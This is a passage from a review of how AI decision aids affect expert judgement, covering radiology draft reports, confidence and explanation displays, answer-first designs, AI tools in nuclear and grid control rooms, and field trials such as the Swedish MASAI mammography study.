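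A mark or a risk score gives the radiologist one piece of information, while an AI draft report describes the whole image. Radiologists working without a draft look at the image, decide what is there and put it into words, but those with a draft may first read that there is a small amount of fluid around the left lung and then look there to check. By then, the draft has already given them a place to look and a name for the finding. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later judgement towards it.

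The draft also makes some errors easier to catch than others. If it reports fluid that is not there, the radiologist can check that sentence against the image and delete it. But to find a small tumour that the draft omits, the radiologist has to search the image as thoroughly as if there were no draft.

Omissions may be the main weakness of these systems. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* describes an AI that writes reports on X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Two readers who did not know which reports were AI-written judged 24% of the AI reports unacceptable, compared with 12% of those by human operators. Invented findings were about equally common in the AI and human reports, at 17% and 14%, but nearly every unacceptable AI report had missed a serious narrowing of an artery.

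A hesitant trainee might write "possible nodule, not sure", which gives the supervisor another clue about where to look again. A language model's fluent draft may lack this clue. Polished wording could plausibly make radiologists less careful, but these studies did not test this, because none compared fluent and awkward drafts with the same errors.

### What happens to time and errors

The most direct test of editing is a small study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), in which one qualified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans. They edited a draft for half the reports and a standard template describing a normal chest for the rest. The researchers produced the drafts by having GPT-4 add findings from the original human reports to the template, then put one to three errors into half of the drafts, including invented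 and missing findings.

The median time per report fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds, though one reader's average time increased. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in reports that began as drafts and 0.38 in those that began as templates. With only 59 reports, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report with drafts to 0.23 more, so the study cannot rule out a substantial increase in errors.

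Its comparison also needs care because a template is a kind of draft. It contains sentences such as "No pleural effusion", and a radiologist who overlooks fluid around the lungs will leave that sentence in place with or without AI. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, true or false, so invented findings were easier to notice than missing ones, which left only ordinary template text. Acosta and colleagues count the errors in the final reports but do not say how many of the inserted errors survived editing, which is needed to estimate h0. Four of the researchers work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

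In a much larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 8.8 million chest X-rays with their reports. Four radiologists then rated whether they would accept reports on 2,145 other images as written, giving 8,580 ratings for each source of reports. They would have signed 70.5% of the AI reports without changes, compared with 73.3% of the reports by radiologists and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, an older general-purpose model. The abstract gives the total for the AI reports as 8,680 in one place, but this is a misprint, since both the design and the percentage fit 8,580.

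*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reports error rates for the same study. Raters found missed findings in 18.5% of the ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of the ratings of human reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. The review's text gives 1,527 false findings for the AI, which would be 17.8%, but its summary table gives 971, which matches the 11.3% and is almost certainly correct.

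The AI reports scored nearly as well as the human ones, but the 8,580 ratings are not independent, because four people rated each image and the same readers' habits affected all the ratings. Nobody edited the reports, so the study cannot show how many errors a radiologist would have corrected or introduced. Willingness to sign is also an awkward measure of safety, because a radiologist who was too trusting would accept more reports and raise the AI's score.

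The same problem affects a later study by Hong's group, in which five radiologists used AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that reading time fell by about a quarter. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* adds that the radiologists approved more drafts without revision as the study went on, which the researchers interpret as growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned correctly that the drafts were good, or become complacent. Researchers could distinguish these by planting equally serious errors in the drafts early and late in the study and comparing how many the radiologists corrected.

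Drafts do not always save time. In an experiment cited by Huang and colleagues, radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing an AI-written impression (the short conclusion of a report) and 12.2 seconds editing one written by a radiologist. They also changed about twice as many words in the AI version. By contrast, radiologists using *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that writes reports on CT scans, reported that their average time fell from 26 to 13 minutes. They also said that they had missed nothing in their own review, but the study relied only on their own accounts and did not measure accuracy.

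Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of AI-written medical reports and rated none as having a low risk of bias. The system wrote the report by itself in 66 of the studies, and clinicians worked with the text during drafting in only 15. Most of the research therefore measures the quality of the draft rather than of the checked report, which is what patient safety depends on.

### From the reading room to the control room

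Readers in the British study needed about half a minute per case, so the ten readers could produce 600 readings in roughly five hours of combined work. A control room crew may need an hour for one scenario. Crews are likely to remember a simulated pipe rupture far longer than a radiologist remembers one mammogram among 60, so researchers could not reuse a scenario after a washout of a few weeks. They could instead follow Acosta and colleagues, who matched two groups of cases for difficulty and alternated which group had the aid.

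The most important result for alarm filters is that experienced specialists missed more cancers when the software showed nothing. An operator with a short, filtered alarm list is in a similar position. Procedures and feedback from the plant give operators some protection that radiologists lack, but this protection is weaker if the same software also filters the later alarms.

Experience is likely to help operators reject a wrong diagnosis, especially when the contradictory readings are easy to see. The first operators of a new reactor design will have less experience to draw on, so they may respond more like the early residents, whose performance improved most with good advice in some studies and fell most with bad advice in nearly all of them.

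A plant's safety case should not use these percentages. In the studies that compared right and wrong advice, accuracy with wrong advice ranged from 20% to 89%, depending on the people, the task and the form of the evidence. The time savings also matter less in a control room, because checking faster does not shorten an operator's shift.

AI could draft shift logs and handover notes in control rooms. The lesson from radiology applies more directly there, but the drafts may be harder to check. A radiologist can compare a draft with the image, which still contains the evidence. An operator checking a log at the end of a twelve-hour shift has recorded plant data but must rely on memory for what the crew noticed, discussed and decided. If the draft leaves out a brief odd noise from a pump, the next crew may never learn of it. Operators could keep the first account independent by writing their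 own notes before asking the AI to look for gaps, but none of these reader studies tested that order for written reports.

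## What the display shows, and when

Operators forget training, and it cannot cover every error an aid might make, but they see the display each time the aid gives advice. The display's designers decide whether the aid explains its answer, whether it shows its confidence level, whether operators must give their own answer before seeing the aid's, and whether the aid offers one answer or several with evidence for and against each. All four choices affect operators' time and workload, and a poor one can make wrong advice harder to reject.

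### Explanations

An explanation should help by giving the operator something to check. Suppose an aid blames a falling water level on the feedwater controller and shows the measured flow beside the commanded flow. If the two match, the operator can see at once that the diagnosis doesn't fit. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept AI recommendations even when they are incorrect. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

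Designers can use that finding to decide what the display shows. An operator can compare two readings in seconds, but checking a paragraph about how controller faults usually develop may take as long as making a fresh diagnosis, and a busy operator will probably skip the check.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested explanations in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each reviewed ten patient cases and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that the patient would need emergency care. They worked in four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, annotations marking the relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

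*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Performance here means how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Suppose participants without AI rated emergencies three points higher on average than other patients. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger.

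Vital signs and laboratory results were on the screen in every condition, so participants could have seen that a misleading prediction did not fit the patient's data. Nurses working without AI easily handled some of the cases that were difficult for the algorithm, yet participants misjudged those cases when they saw its prediction. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations shown alone had effects similar to the prediction's, both good and bad, but weaker. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

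Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their concern without treating anyone, so these percentages cannot be applied to a control room. The annotations also competed with a much more conspicuous bar. Showing the contradictory reading in red might have worked better, but the experiment did not test that. Still, the reversal is a serious warning, and an average would have hidden it. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, AI would raise average performance as long as about two in three were good. The researchers therefore want tests to report results separately for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.

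### How much of the automation to show

Control room designers have long had to decide how much of the automation operators should see. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that engineers use the word "transparency" for two opposite approaches. Operators *see into* an automatic system when the display shows its goals, activities and inner workings. They *see through* it when it works so unobtrusively that they seem to be dealing directly with the process. Electronic stability control in a car, for example, corrects a loss of grip without the driver having to think about it. This second approach is dangerous when the hidden automation acts on data from a faulty sensor, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX.

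*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator used displays designed to make the automation's workings visible. In the first two, the displays showed automation that acts on individual components, such as controllers, protections and interlocks (devices that block an action until it is safe). Crews appeared to perform better with these displays. In the third, the automation carried out procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not recur.

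The third result is more relevant to an AI aid that diagnoses faults, because such an aid is more like the procedure automation than an interlock. The results may have differed because an interlock's status is one extra fact about a valve the operator is already watching, whereas a display about an automated agent is a second thing to follow alongside the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 Halden experiment as evidence that showing operators what automation is doing can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

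Results from other fields are also mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a US military framework for showing people what an automated agent is doing and why. Performance and trust sometimes improved as the displays showed more, but the effects on workload and situation awareness were weak or inconsistent. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. Designers therefore still have to decide what operators need to see, even if operators can call up more detail.

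For AI too complex to understand fully, Skraaning and colleagues propose "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale for what the system does. The rationale would be easier to follow than a full account, but as with any explanation, operators would need a quick way to check it against the plant.

### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows operators which answers most need checking, so they can spend their limited time on those. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial by the Lahore group that had earlier planted errors in AI advice. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control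 group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, intended to set realistic expectations, and a numerical confidence rating with a traffic light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

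Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). Everyone in the trial had already taken a course on AI, so this gain came on top of any benefit from the course. But the interval is wide, and the study is a preprint, posted in June 2026. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. An average score also cannot show whether the signals made physicians reject some good advice.

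The planted errors may have made the signals look more useful than they would be in practice. A language model might easily spot a mistake that a researcher wrote into an answer but miss one it would have made itself. GPT-5.1, which produced the advice, was also one of the three models that rated it.

Any confidence signal can be high when the answer is wrong, because the software usually bases both on the same data and training. A bad sensor or a gap in the training data can therefore distort both. For example, a model trained to recognise twenty faults could match a twenty-first to the most similar of those twenty and report high confidence. Adding more models helps only if they don't all make the same errors.

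Operators may also check a wrong answer less when the aid marks it as certain than they would with no signal. Suppose an aid makes 60 errors in 1,000 diagnoses and operators normally catch half of them. With a signal, they catch 80% of the errors marked as doubtful but, because they feel reassured, only 20% of those marked as certain. If the signal marks 40 of the 60 errors as doubtful, operators catch 36 instead of 30. If it marks only 20, they catch 24, and the plant would be better off without it. With these invented figures, the signal has to mark at least half the errors as doubtful for operators to catch as many as they would without it.

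Medical studies provide some evidence of this effect. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses, but their performance fell when the AI was highly certain. Clinicians' confidence is also an unreliable guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, their accuracy was 62.5% when the aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy.

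A coloured light takes only a moment to read, so most of the extra workload comes from checking the answers it marks as doubtful. If the light were nearly always orange, the crew would either have to check nearly every diagnosis or learn to ignore the light. Under the Lahore rules, even a recommendation rated 99% gets an orange light, which is cautious but could lead to either result in daily use.

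### Answering before the aid does

A radiologist who reads an AI draft before looking at the image may anchor on the draft. One remedy is to hide the aid's answer until the user has recorded their own, so that they have an independent opinion to compare with it.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the timing of AI advice with 240 trainee teachers in China. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Half the recommendations were wrong. When the recommendation was wrong, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.91 times as high in the group that answered first as in the group that saw the advice first (95% interval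 1.41 to 2.59). When it was correct, the odds were 0.82 times as high, but the interval (0.60 to 1.13) includes 1, so the result is consistent with no difference between the two groups.

The uncertain loss on correct advice could still outweigh the gain on wrong advice, because a useful aid is right far more often than it is wrong. The table applies Yan's odds ratios to invented starting accuracies of 40% with wrong advice and 80% with correct advice.

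| | Sees the advice first | Answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 40% | 56% |
| Accuracy with correct advice | 80% | 77% |
| Overall, if half the advice is wrong | 60% | 66% |
| Overall, if 6% of the advice is wrong | 78% | 75% |

On these assumptions, answering first improves average accuracy only if the aid is wrong more than about one time in six. With a more accurate aid, answering first would still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were much more harmful than the ones it added. The true effect when the advice is correct could also be zero, in which case answering first adds no errors. To find out, a plant would need a larger experiment that used realistic error rates and tested operators instead of trainee teachers.

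Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing its findings. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its findings from the start improved their accuracy only marginally because they also followed some of its errors.

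Radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This would be a bad side effect in a control room, where an operator's disagreement with an aid is a good reason to involve the rest of the crew. A display could prompt operators to tell the supervisor when they disagree with the aid.

However, people don't always keep their first answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before getting AI support. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer in 395 of 499 cases, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Clinicians may revise more readily when the AI is clearly better than they are.

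A language model can also anchor on the person's opinion. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared AI that gave its opinion before the clinician with AI that gave it after. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the AI went second and 3% of those where it went first. To avoid this in a control room, the software should store the operator's view but withhold it from the model until the model has given its own.

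Making people answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which are meant to stop people from accepting advice automatically. They don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

In Fogliato's study, radiologists took no longer when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, but other forcing methods, such as making people wait for the AI's answer, have added time. Control room crews are partly protected from this delay because they can start their symptom-oriented procedures without a diagnosis. Hiding a diagnosis for a minute may therefore do little harm, although hiding an alarm could be very harmful.

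### One answer or several

Showing only the aid's top diagnosis encourages the operator to accept or reject it, and an operator who rejects it has to start again. A list of possible causes gives the operator alternatives to compare. For a falling water level, the aid might list a controller fault and a leaking pipe, and note that rising containment pressure would point to the leak rather than the fault. The operator then knows to check containment pressure to decide between them.

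The available evidence supports this only indirectly. The medical review describes a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more when it gave instructions than when it presented information neutrally. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did. People often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. But showing less of an answer is not always safer. In another experiment, cited by *AI Watchdog*, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

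A longer list takes longer to read, and the crew may discuss unlikely causes while conditions in the plant get worse. A list can also look complete when the real fault is missing. Designers could limit this risk by always including "none of these" as an option and listing the readings that none of the suggested causes explains.

A direct test would give licensed crews the same faults with either a single diagnosis or a list of possible causes with the evidence for and against each. For some faults, the list should omit the true cause. The researchers would need to record time and workload as well as errors, because a list that improved accuracy in a quiet exercise might take too long to use in an upset.

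### New designs for control rooms

Cho and Lee (2026) designed a screen for abnormal events, when a crew is trying to prevent a reactor trip, in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*. A yellow panel shows the most likely plant state and the matching procedure, and the time left before a trip appears beside the panel. A plant diagram colours the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. Another panel shows whether the plant meets each of the procedure's entry conditions and warns if an instrument seems faulty. Operators can select any item to see current values and trends.

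The entry conditions are probably the best safeguard, since an operator can compare a "false" in the table with a real reading in a few seconds. However, AI models also generate or support the information used to check the diagnosis, so the checks may not be fully independent of it. Cho and Lee put the other possible diagnoses, with their confidence levels, behind a click on the yellow panel, so operators see one answer first and a busy crew may not open the others. Hiding the alternatives saves reading time, but an experiment is needed to determine whether that is worth the risk. Cho and Lee have built the interface but leave its evaluation with operators to future work.

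Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic program, PRO-AID, compares live readings with models of normal plant behaviour and calculates the probability of different faults. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how engineers added a language model that explains PRO-AID's diagnoses but does not make them. A symbolic engine, which works with explicit logical rules, turns PRO-AID's reasoning into a structured form and limits what the language model can say. The language model can also answer operators' questions about the system and its sensors.

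This arrangement should prevent many invented explanations, and it lets engineers examine the diagnostic reasoning separately from the prose. But if the plant model omits a type of fault, the diagnosis may be wrong, and the language model may still explain it fluently. Argonne tried the system at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor components, where it diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem to the operators. The trial was a useful demonstration of the software, but because the diagnosis was correct, it doesn't show whether operators would reject a wrong one.

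In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology proposes using several language-model agents with separate jobs. One might track alarms, another might look up procedures, and a reviewer might challenge unsupported claims and old readings. Each agent works from a snapshot of the plant, so its answer may be out of date when it appears. Hildebrandt therefore wants displays to show the source and time of the information behind a claim. He also warns that agents can agree too readily and produce more conversation than operators can follow. The paper does not report an experiment with operators.

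Of the nuclear displays described here, only the Halden ones have been tested in controlled experiments with licensed crews, and those displays showed conventional automation. Reviewers can check the colours, labels and layout of the newer designs against the NRC's display guidelines, NUREG-0700. But testing whether a crew notices a confident wrong diagnosis on Cho and Lee's yellow panel requires showing the crew one during a simulator exercise.

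## What has been seen where AI aids are in daily use

Researchers can choose when the aid is wrong in a simulator but not in daily use, where its errors often go unnoticed. Field studies therefore rarely show how people respond to wrong advice. They can show, for example, how patients fare over two years and what people can still do without the aid after months of using it. The strongest field evidence is a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening. Before-and-after studies are weaker because other things change at the same time. Company figures often have no comparison, and surveys record opinions. For nuclear plants, there is little beyond company figures and press reports.

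### Documents and condition reports in nuclear plants

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year and that most had accepted, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). These figures show how many plants have access to the software, but not how many people use it or what they do with its answers.

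Much of this access is to NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon (2026) built with three industry bodies and launched in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its two parts. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other searches accounts of past events by meaning, so an engineer who asks about a vibrating pump might also find a report that mentions only a worn bearing. Plants tried both for six months before the launch. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) adds that NIVA draws on private industry information, including operating records, as well as public NRC documents.

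Neither part operates equipment, and the licensing rules would not let either use a reactor's controls. The answers cite source records, so users can check them. But Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and plans a pilot for late 2026. If a crew consulted that assistant during an event, it would become part of Bye's control loop.

Plants also use AI to sort condition reports, in which staff record anything that is wrong. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* gives examples ranging from broken office chairs to leaks. Experienced staff spend tens of hours reading the reports and deciding how urgent each one is, which costs the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Idaho National Laboratory developed a program, MIRACLE, to automate some of this work, and Nuclearn sells another. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*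 reports that Nuclearn's tools can also help staff assess whether a change to a plant needs the NRC's approval, a more consequential judgement than how to file a minor condition report.

Sorting mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a plant writes 10,000 condition reports a year, 100 of them matter for safety, and the software marks five of those as minor. Staff who read only the reports marked important will never see the five. If they also read a random 5% of the reports marked minor, about 500 a year, they will find a misfiled one roughly once every four years. For an even chance of finding one within a year, they would have to read about 1,300 of them. It would be quicker to run the software on a few hundred old reports that experts have already judged important, provided the developers did not train it on them. People misfile reports too, so the plant should test its human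 sorters on the same set.

Nuclearn's newest product, Equipment AI, suggests that AI in nuclear plants is no longer limited to paperwork. Nuclearn (2026) announced in July that the product combines live sensor data with maintenance records to help staff diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms in real time. The company says that several plants already use it and have significantly improved their alarm response times, but gives no figures for the improvement. It describes the users as engineers, who face a steady stream of low-level alarms, and not as control room crews.

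### Whether paperwork is safety work

The industry argues that using AI to draft documents saves experts' time. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI drafts regulatory and safety documents in a fraction of the usual time, which leaves more time to develop and test the safety measures themselves. He estimates that AI gets the work 70% to 90% done, and says the expert must examine the result and remains responsible for it. The US Department of Energy also says that licensing involves repeated manual reviews and minor clerical adjustments that can take years.

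In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf reject this description of the work. They argue that a licence application is a means of ensuring that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Engineers who write a safety case have to ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and which barriers would stop it, and the document records their reasoning. They criticise a Microsoft proposal in which the user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application, because they say anyone who needed to ask that would not be qualified to work on a licence.

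Neither of them opposes nuclear power. The AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* reports Guerra's view that nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. The institute has since asked the US government, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, to forbid generative AI in nuclear permitting altogether.

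One argument against using language models to draft hazard analyses is that they make too many mistakes. This relies partly on a 2024 OpenAI test of short factual questions, which is weak evidence about newer models or software that retrieves and cites the source record. A stronger argument is that even if the draft were flawless, an engineer could sign it without being able to explain it.

A drafting tool mostly saves typing if engineers work out the hazards before they write, but it can hide gaps in their reasoning that they would otherwise have found while writing. Both probably happen. To estimate how often, an experiment could have engineers prepare the same safety analysis with or without AI, then question them about it and ask them to find a planted gap. Condition reports raise the same issue, because staff learn which pumps are wearing out by reading hundreds of routine ones.

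Tamara Kneese of the research institute Data & Society told Communications of the ACM that she worries about plants using AI without regulatory scrutiny, and that trial and error has no place in nuclear facilities (*Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*).

### Over-reliance without time pressure

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute in Washington writes about regulators and risk analysts who review safety submissions over months. Stein accepts, up to a point, that document work should be safer than control room work because nobody has to decide within minutes. Several people review each submission, and each must justify their conclusions in writing, so they have more chances to catch an error than a crew has in an upset.

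But slow work also gives bad habits time to develop. After two years with a reliable aid, a reviewer may take it as evidence that a submission has no problems when the aid flags nothing. Because the submissions are long and dense, it is tempting to let the software read them. Staff who no longer do routine checks by hand lose the skill to notice when the software gets one wrong. When several people review a document, each may assume that a colleague has checked the AI's part. Stein points out that the written justification is no safeguard if it merely repeats the AI's reasoning.

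Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence, because regulators have only begun to use such tools. He takes most of his mechanisms from medicine and aviation, where decisions take seconds or minutes. In one randomised study he cites, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, roughly 72% to 80% of the advice would have to be accurate for the gains to offset the losses. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for an engineer with a month to read a safety report. Stein's four hazards are plausible and worth monitoring, but they are still predictions.

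He proposes tracking how often reviewers change the AI's conclusions and how many deliberately inserted errors they find. As with the radiologists who approved more drafts over time, fewer changes could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers are reading less carefully, and only the inserted errors can be used to tell which.

### Grid and process control rooms

AI already advises operators in some control rooms outside the nuclear industry. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, uses a tool called GridOptions. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes it as one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room. When the forecast for the next 24 hours shows too much power flowing through part of the network, GridOptions suggests ways to reroute it. It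 gives operators several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation.

The nuclear experiments have not yet tested this kind of display. Its three designers, two of whom work for TenneT, say that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they give this as a reason for the design and do not support it with measurements of operators' decisions.

In two sessions in the control room, senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, it was too early to commit to a plan because the weather could still change the situation. Within the day, they wanted a set of plans to use in stages as the forecast became clearer. In real time, the problem was clear and they needed one plan quickly.

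Koster and colleagues concluded that no single way of working with the AI would suit all three situations. They also found the present tool too one-sided, because it informs operators but they cannot steer it. In their proposed design for a sudden outage, the operator tells the software which region to examine and gives it less than five minutes to search. Operators would still do part of the problem-solving, which should help them stay in practice. But an operator who points the search at the wrong region will get a good answer to the wrong problem, much like the nuclear operator who asks a language model only about controller faults.

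Operators mostly use GridOptions hours before anyone has to act, so they have time to compare its options. A nuclear crew planning a power reduction for the next day has similar time, but a crew that has just had a reactor trip does not.

Honeywell launched a language-model assistant for oil, gas and other process plants in March 2026, after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies. *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) reports the company's claim that the assistant predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average. Extra minutes would help a crew, but a tool could also be early for every alarm by giving a warning every ten minutes. The lead time therefore means little without the number of false warnings and missed incidents.

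### Draft reports in a working hospital

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (JAMA Network Open, 2025) examines the routine use of AI draft reports at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in the Chicago area. It compares 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote with AI drafts and the same number written without them, between November 2023 and April 2024. Radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds per report with a draft and 189.2 seconds without one, a saving of 15.5%. Other doctors reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality.

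The time saving is more believable than one from a laboratory because the study covered real patients on ordinary working days. However, the study was not randomised, and the reports with drafts may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not correct for. The accuracy result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if half of the 800 reports came from each group and about one in twenty had a serious problem, the study could easily have missed a real difference of up to three percentage points. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the drafts' own errors the radiologists corrected, which experiments on editing have not measured either.

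The software could also raise an alert when an X-ray seemed to show a collapsed lung. Across 97,651 examinations, it detected 72.7% of the unexpected, clinically significant cases and correctly raised no alert for 99.9% of the rest. An alert of this quality deserves immediate attention. But the software missed more than one case in four, so a radiologist who took the absence of an alert as an all-clear would be making the mistake that the British mammogram readers seem to have made.

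### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, is the best evidence on what happens to patients when specialists use AI every day. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, software first scored each examination for cancer risk, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score and, on riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

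Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. These early results did not show whether the AI group was also missing cancers. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, did show this, through a count of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

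| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The largest acceptable increase, set beforehand, was 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that it is better.

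The last row of the table makes the AI look slightly better than it is. Random assignment should give both groups about the same rate of cancer, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had found about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the rate of interval cancers was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Most of the extra cancers must be ones that would have appeared after follow-up ended or would never have caused harm.

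The trial offers some reassurance about over-reliance. Reader studies show that specialists using an aid can miss more of the cancers it overlooks than they would without it. If this happened to the Swedish radiologists, the benefits elsewhere were large enough to hide it. But the trial compared two complete ways of organising the work, so it cannot separate the effect of the aid's marks from the effect of sending the riskiest examinations to two readers. Nuclear plants cannot run an equivalent of MASAI because serious accidents are far too rare to use as an outcome.

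### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

MASAI measured people working with their aid, while *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers what happens when people who use an aid have to work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

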